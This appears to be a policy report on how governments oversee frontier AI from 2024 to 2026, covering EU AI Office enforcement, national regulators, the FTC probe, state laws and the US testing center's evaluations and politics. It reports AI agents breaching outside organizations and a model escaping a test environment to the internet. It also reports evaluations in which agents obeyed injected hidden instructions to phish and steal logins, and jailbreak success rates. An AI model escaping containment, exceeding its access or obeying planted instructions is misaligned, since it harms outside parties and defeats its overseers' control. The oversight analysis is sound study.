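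Unlike the network, the G20 includes China, which makes it a better place to negotiate limits on dangerous AI. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block or weaken a deal. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of both countries. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), also from Chatham House, argues that Britain should advance cooperation among middle powers. Those countries could agree on incident reporting or pool their testers without waiting for the United States and China, though they have few leading developers to apply the rules to.

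Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, the network's modest work could prove more valuable than it looks now. Governments negotiating in a hurry would need tests they all trusted, and the institutes took more than a year and a half to agree on a guide to the simplest ones.

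## Regulators with legal powers and their work with the institutes, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Office is the only member of the international network that can fine an AI company. It tests models, as the British institute does, and since August 2, 2026 it can demand access to them and punish a company that refuses. Most other governments separate testing from enforcement, so an official with legal power has to act on what the testers find. A few laws set out how the findings reach that official. Elsewhere, it depends on officials in different agencies talking to each other.

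### An office inside the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024. The office is part of the Commission, not a separate organization. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90*, describes it as a "function" of the Commission and makes any reference to the office in the Act legally a reference to the Commission.

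The office's powers are therefore more secure than its independence. Only the EU's legislature can remove those powers, which is more protection than the British or American institute has. But the office's staff work in the Commission's digital policy department, which also promotes AI in Europe, and the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. An official who wanted to fine an American company during a trade dispute would need political support from the Commission's leadership.

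In 2026, after the news about Claude Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, answered that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

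### What the office can demand from a developer

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had duties under the Act since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The makers of these models must also:

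- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since August 2026 it has been able to require documents and information. Under the rules reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states, if the documents and information aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

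The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use and possibly beyond. The Commission sets the deadline and can make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see which tests the evaluators run.

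The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. These measures include keeping a model off the market. However, the Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, so it would have been of little use with Mythos 5.1.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay up to €900 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in theory owe 15% of its sales, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

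Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favors fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales triple in a year, that maximum is about 1% of its current sales.

The Commission can fine a company that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules, gives incomplete or misleading answers, ignores a required measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The fine for refusing access most clearly separates the office from the institutes, which can only repeat their request. Before imposing a fine, the Commission shows the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

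### Sixty scientists who can raise an alarm

A scientific panel can prompt the office to act. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair.

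If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, a simple majority of its members can vote to send the office a "qualified alert". The alert must give reasons and describe the facts, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The office has two weeks to process a complete alert, and must either start using its powers or close the matter, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

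This is probably the clearest route in any country from a test result to legal action. If the British institute published evidence that a model on sale in Europe could carry out an attack its developer had said it couldn't, a panel member could bring the report to the rest of the panel. If they voted for an alert, the office would have to decide within two weeks whether to demand documents, test the model or require changes. It could decide to do none of these, and it could also start without an alert.

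Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers during the year before the Commission's full enforcement powers began. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

The Commission can also hire independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to run evaluations. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but the people who know most about testing frontier models have often learned by working with the companies. The Commission might also have to consider an institute's access agreements with those companies.

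### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the products people use. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Each member state chooses market surveillance authorities to check products on its market, and these authorities supervise most AI systems.

This division caused trouble when one company made both the model and the product, because a national authority might investigate a chatbot while the Commission investigated the model inside it. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise such products, but it didn't clearly exclude national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the office sole charge of two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group. The second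 is AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, or that themselves qualify as such a platform or search engine.

| Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sold by the company that made its model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant built into one of the largest social networks | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a software firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
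| AI in a medical device, even if the device maker also made the model | National authority |
| AI that helps run an electricity grid, even if its maker also made the model | National authority |
| An employer's use of another company's chatbot to assess its staff | National authority |

The office's sole authority began on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. This is the main case of legal centralization in AI oversight so far, and as with the European Central Bank, it did not require a merger. National authorities still supervise most businesses that use AI. They also supervise the exceptions to the office's sole authority, which cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, banks, police, border control and courts.

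EU lawmakers justified the change partly as a way to make oversight more coherent, since the office already supervised the models. They also noted that member states had been slow to set up their own arrangements, which had made compliance harder for companies.

The office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and some additional powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms, with help from national police if the company resists. They can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties to force it to cooperate.

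A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the law can no longer pursue the case on its own under the AI Act. It has to send the office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, eight times as long as it has for an alert from the scientific panel. If a chatbot is harming people in one country, that country's regulator could wait four months and then learn that the office won't act. The office must give its reasons, and it must warn the national authority before taking a product off that country's market.

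For now, the office can mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules on these systems, because the same law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. One of the bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply only on December 2, 2026. Under the Omnibus, the office is also to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the ordinary budget negotiations.

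Compulsory powers can make it harder to share information with institutes abroad. The office may use information it collects under its powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a British tester who wanted it would probably have to get it from the company.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The office's first major cases concern incidents during tests at two companies. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

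Virkkunen described the requests without naming the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. She gave some of these details to the scientific panel on October 9, at its special meeting on loss of control.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies have turnovers far above €500 million, so the 3% limit would apply to them.

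It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this excludes both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

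The disagreement is about when a developer's duties begin. The Commission can point out that a company has to assess a model's risks before selling it, so a badly contained test is a failure in work the Act requires. The lawyers can reply that this reading leaves almost nothing of the exemption for work before release. Much depends on facts that perhaps only the companies know, such as whether the model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. If it was, the exemption wouldn't protect its developer. The Act also denies the exemption to tests in "real world conditions", but its drafters had planned trials in mind, and it is hard to describe an agent's escape from a simulation as one.

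The lawyers probably have the better reading of the text for a model that no customer could yet use. If a court agreed, the office would have strong powers over a model from the day of its release but very weak ones in the months before, when the British institute has warned that risks now appear. The legislature could close the gap, but amending the Act would take time, and the last amendments mostly postponed or simplified its rules.

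### South Korea: a route through the science minister

South Korea keeps AI testing separate from enforcement, but the same minister oversees both. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, authorizes the Korean institute, lists its tasks and lets the government fund them. The tasks include analyzing risks, developing test methods and standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting the Act's safety rules. The Act doesn't give the institute a right to demand a model for testing.

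The safety rules apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the science minister. Large foreign companies must name a representative in South Korea to deal with officials.

An institute finding can lead to legal action if the minister acts on it. For example, if a developer reports that its system can't help with cyberattacks and the institute's tests show that it can, the minister could treat this as grounds to suspect a breach, demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to stop or correct the violation. The institute can't start any of these steps itself, but it doesn't have to persuade an unrelated agency that the finding matters.

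A company that ignores the minister's order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a frontier developer, the order itself and the bad publicity would matter far more than the fine.

### Japan: advice without penalties

Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no fines for those that don't. Its main purpose is to increase the development and use of AI, which the government considered too low in Japan.

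Japan's government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. The Japanese institute's tests could inform this work, since several ministries already coordinate the institute's activities. However, the government can only request changes through this process. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualized images of real people, and the minister responsible said the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved.

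Those measures would have to come from other laws. Japan's data protection regulator, for instance, warned OpenAI in June 2023 about collecting sensitive personal data without consent. If the institute found that a model leaks personal data, that regulator could respond by opening its own inquiry. There is no equivalent regulator for a model that can help design a weapon, so ministers would have to rely on persuasion or find a security law that applies.

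Japan's approach may work better than it appears to, because large companies there often follow official guidance even when it carries no penalties, though foreign developers have less reason to do so.

### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has many regulators with legal powers, but none is specifically responsible for frontier models. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. The principles have no legal force, so each regulator still has to rely on the laws it already enforces. The AI bill that might have changed this lapsed before ministers introduced it.

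| Field | Regulator | When it can act on AI | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Information Commissioner's Office | A system uses personal data unlawfully | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Communications | Ofcom | An online service fails to protect users from illegal content, or children from harmful content | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
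| Competition and consumers | Competition and Markets Authority | A company abuses its market power or misleads consumers | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority | A bank, insurer or other authorized firm uses AI in ways that break financial rules | Fine with no fixed maximum |
| Medicines | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | A product counts as a medical device | Removal from the market |

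After users made sexualized images of real people with Grok, two regulators opened investigations, but each could examine only the part of the case that fell under its own law. Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026. It soon explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of such images by the separate Grok service because of how the Act treats chatbots. In February the data protection regulator opened its own investigation of both X and its sister company xAI, which makes Grok.

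The UK institute can pass findings to any of these regulators, and its founders wanted it to, but no law requires it to refer a case or a regulator to respond. A regulator that did respond would normally use its own powers to gather evidence, since a test result doesn't by itself prove a breach of data protection or financial law. All the regulators in the table except the medicines agency also meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which helps with problems that fall under more than one regulator.

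This arrangement works reasonably well when AI causes a familiar harm in a familiar setting. If the institute found that a bank's chatbot could be tricked into revealing customers' accounts, the financial and data protection regulators would both have grounds to act. The arrangement works badly for the dangers the institute was set up to study. Suppose its testers find, before release, that a model gives beginners reliable instructions for making a nerve agent. The model has not exposed personal data, misled consumers or been used to treat patients, and it is not yet available to British users. The institute could tell the developer, ministers and the security services, and they could ask the company to delay the release.

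### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The United States has no general AI regulator, and bills to create one were still before Congress in December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has gone further with its existing powers than any other federal agency. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

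Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which doesn't depend on any AI law. A company deceives customers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to them, such as saying its model can't do something that it can. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that calls its model safe could therefore face a legal risk that it wouldn't face if it admitted the model's flaws.

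A finding by the US center could become evidence in such a case. If the center had told a company that testers could easily get around its safeguards, and the company then advertised those safeguards as reliable, the warning would help prove deception. But the center has no duty to refer findings to the FTC. The FTC would more likely get them from the company, because a subpoena for safety documents could also cover feedback from government testers.

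That possibility could damage the voluntary system, because a company's lawyers may advise it to share less with testers whose notes could later appear in court. The danger is somewhat reduced because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. Instead, it obtains an order against the company, with fines for later violations.

### Duties under California and New York law

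American developers of frontier models also have duties under state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million face its strictest rules. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

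Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. No state body tests the models or approves their release.

An institute's finding can matter under this law because the law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the US center or the British institute told a developer about a serious danger and the developer then published a reassuring assessment, the attorney general could use the finding to show that the assessment was misleading. The attorney general would first have to learn of the finding. That information might come from an employee rather than the testers, since the law protects certain employees who report dangers.

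California's incident rules have a gap much like Europe's. A model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it to the state.

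New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and publish annual reports on them. Banks and insurers know the department as a demanding supervisor. If the new office hires people who can read an evaluation critically, it could become the first US state body able to judge an institute's findings for itself.

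## The US center under the second Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute stayed open but lost its original list of tasks, and companies no longer had to report their own test results. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with American leadership in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

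Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. The American delegation to the Paris summit that month, led by Vice President JD Vance, included no one from the institute. News outlets then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The reports alarmed the institute's supporters because the institute was barely a year old and most of its staff were new. NIST's cuts in the following weeks were much smaller.

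### A new name and a new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The old institute's standards had been voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone.

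The table compares the institute's 2024 strategy with the center's mission since the renaming, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The center since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
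| Risks | A broad range, including deceptive AI-generated content | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign models | No special task | Look for backdoors and foreign influence, and track how widely people use the models |
| Other governments | Build a network of institutes around AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

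Opinions differed on how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic". MacKenzie was mostly right about the testing. The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff, and it kept working on hacking and weapons, which had been the institute's most urgent subjects. Stanciuc's description fits the rest of the mission better, because the center was also given the task of protecting American companies from foreign rules. The old institute had no such task, and it gives an evaluator a reason to judge American models leniently.

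The action plan, released in July 2025, gave the center more to do. Officials told it to work with the developers of American models to evaluate them for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a further task, in which NIST and the center would work with industry to include AI in the standards and plans that organizations use when systems fail. These tasks gave the center a clearer role in the administration's policy than it had in the spring.

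### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

The center's first big publication under its new name was an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised American investors and officials in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones across 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks the center had built with universities and federal agencies.

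The security results were the most striking. In one set of tests, agents doing an ordinary job for a user encountered hidden instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those running on frontier American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

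The center also tested for propaganda. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones did.

Lutnick summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The center's own scores are less one-sided. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, includes some of them. The first column of scores in the table gives the best result by any American model on each test. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only American model in the comparison that anyone could download, like the Chinese models.

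| Test (% solved) | Best American model | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Capture-the-flag hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
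| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

DeepSeek was far behind in hacking but only about one point behind in general knowledge. It also beat gpt-oss on all but the two hacking tests, though gpt-oss is a much smaller model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest of any model in the mathematics contest. A business that wanted to run a model on its own computers would therefore have had good reasons to choose a Chinese one, but Lutnick's summary did not mention them.

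The center also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks to reach a similar level of performance. This is useful to a buyer considering that model, but it can't support a general claim about American prices.

The jailbreaking result matters most to companies that build products on these models and want them to refuse harmful requests. It matters much less for stopping a determined attacker, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The center acknowledged this limit in a 2026 assessment of another Chinese model.

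The censorship scores varied widely by language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese and 7% when they asked in English. An average across languages would have overstated the problem for American users and understated it for users in China. The testers had expanded their question set since the DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare the two reports' scores.

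None of this suggests that political appointees changed the results. The center published enough numbers for readers to see where Lutnick had exaggerated, which is a good reason to let it publish.

### The gap with Chinese models in 2026

In 2026 the center put more effort into estimating how far Chinese models were behind American ones. It combined results from many tests into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance after gaining 400 points. With a single score, the center could compare models that are good at different things and find the date when an American model had the same score as a Chinese one.

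By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center tested in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap was smaller for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so it was about four months behind. The British institute's estimate for open-weight models in hacking is similar, at four to seven months, but two models from different companies don't establish a trend.

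On July 23 the British and American testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, one of which required the model to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target machine, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

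The other test was "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models was smaller than it appears from the scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers also called the work preliminary, partly because they could run only a few tests on the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot hosted.

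Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, so companies had about four days to read the assessment before anyone could download the model. The center got the joint report out quickly even though its director had just resigned.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but Burns lasted only four days. A department official thanked Burns but told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

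The two accounts are compatible, since the department never explained why it changed direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute could be a reason to worry about a director's loyalties, but in such a small field, ruling out one company's former staff makes it much harder to find a good director. The administration didn't avoid Anthropic's technology in the same way. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's Mythos Preview model that same month.

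Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took the job instead, and the center's testing grew under him. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the center had expanded its agreements with companies. Fall said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

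Fall resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the departure to CyberScoop without explaining it. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors. There is much stronger evidence that Burns was ousted than that Fall was.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue, became acting director of the center. Raman still held both jobs in November. A part-time head can keep existing projects going, but probably has less time and standing to argue with the White House over what the center may publish.

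### What the center stopped publishing

The restrictions began before Fall left. In May the Commerce Department removed a page section about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate system for testing models' hacking ability. According to *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers.

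That list doesn't include the center, whose mission already limited it to leading unclassified evaluations. The order made that limit matter more, because other agencies would now be responsible for the most sensitive tests of hacking ability.

A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. There was a reasonable case for a short pause, since officials setting up a classified testing system would want to decide first which results could help an attacker. But the same concern could justify a permanent halt, and the Journal's story gave no end date.

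The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17 and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. By early December, the center's publication list at NIST also included work on GLM-5.3, released in August, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. It also listed a draft on measuring whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks, open for public comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's November 8 report that the center had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad, though some of the documents may have come out after the article.

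Every model named on the list since the center was renamed in 2025 is Chinese. The center also evaluates American models, but it has not published a full report on one since the joint tests of late 2024. The 2026 summaries for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 omit the censorship scores that both 2025 evaluations included.

Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on June 26. He accepted that the NSA had the expertise to deal with national security threats, but argued that the center's public findings helped outside researchers improve their tests and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked that the center and the NSA work side by side, with the center publishing as much as possible.

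Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 (Khanna, 2026). He asked why the directors had gone, why the department had removed the agreements page and why it had blocked reports. He also asked about the risks from Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped a test environment and reached the internet that month, and whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by September 1.

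Khanna pointed out that Trump's own action plan had directed the center to study Chinese censorship. But the plan required the center to publish those evaluations only "as appropriate", so officials can withhold them without violating it. A law that required publication, with an exception for dangerous details, would give Congress a much stronger basis for holding officials accountable.

### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

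The center's third name came from a government-wide change in terminology. Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered the executive branch to use it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The center was still called CAISI in mid-August. NIST had revised its main AI page to use the new term by September 30, and the center had become CAISSI by early November.

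The center's mission is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center hasn't narrowed its work to superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than people, though its name could suggest that. The wording differs slightly on voluntary standards. Under the 2025 version, which SSTI reproduced, the center was to work on them with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the current version mentions only NIST staff.

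Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. It is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups.

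A month later the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House answered questions about the center with a statement on the Force and on a report about AI risks that Trump had requested from his science advisers.

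No public document places the center under the Force. Formally, it is still part of NIST, and Raman is still responsible for it. The Force could use the center's testers to check models, or rely on the NSA and other intelligence agencies, which Clayton already oversees. Relying on those agencies would leave the center with little to do on the risks the White House cares about most.

### Closeness to the president

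Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. The article compares the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its results and sets national safety standards, so a car maker with White House connections can't easily hide a bad score.

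Others think the new arrangement could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is only $10 million a year. They have a point about attention. Transformer argues that American testing has had little influence on what happens to the models. By the summer of 2026, a small group around the president was making the important decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how chief of staff Susie Wiles took up Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system. A testing center is more useful if it can warn Wiles within hours than if its reports are delayed at the Commerce Department.

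But the center's access to the White House also exposes it to disputes there. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had clashed by June, and two of the president's main AI advisers had left or were leaving. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) faults the administration for weakening agencies, pursuing contradictory goals and being open to outside interests. In these conditions, the center could easily lose influence if its patron lost an argument about something else.

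The informality of the center's relationship with the White House is probably a bigger problem than its closeness. Congress can call Lutnick to explain an order to withhold a report, but if a White House aide suggests withholding it in a phone call, there may be no order to find, and presidents often resist letting their advisers testify. The critics have the better case so far, because the administration removed a director, apparently over a former employer, and restricted publication, while the promised benefits have mostly not materialized. A formal reporting line with a duty to publish could keep most of the advantages of access with much less risk.

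### Three bills for a regulator

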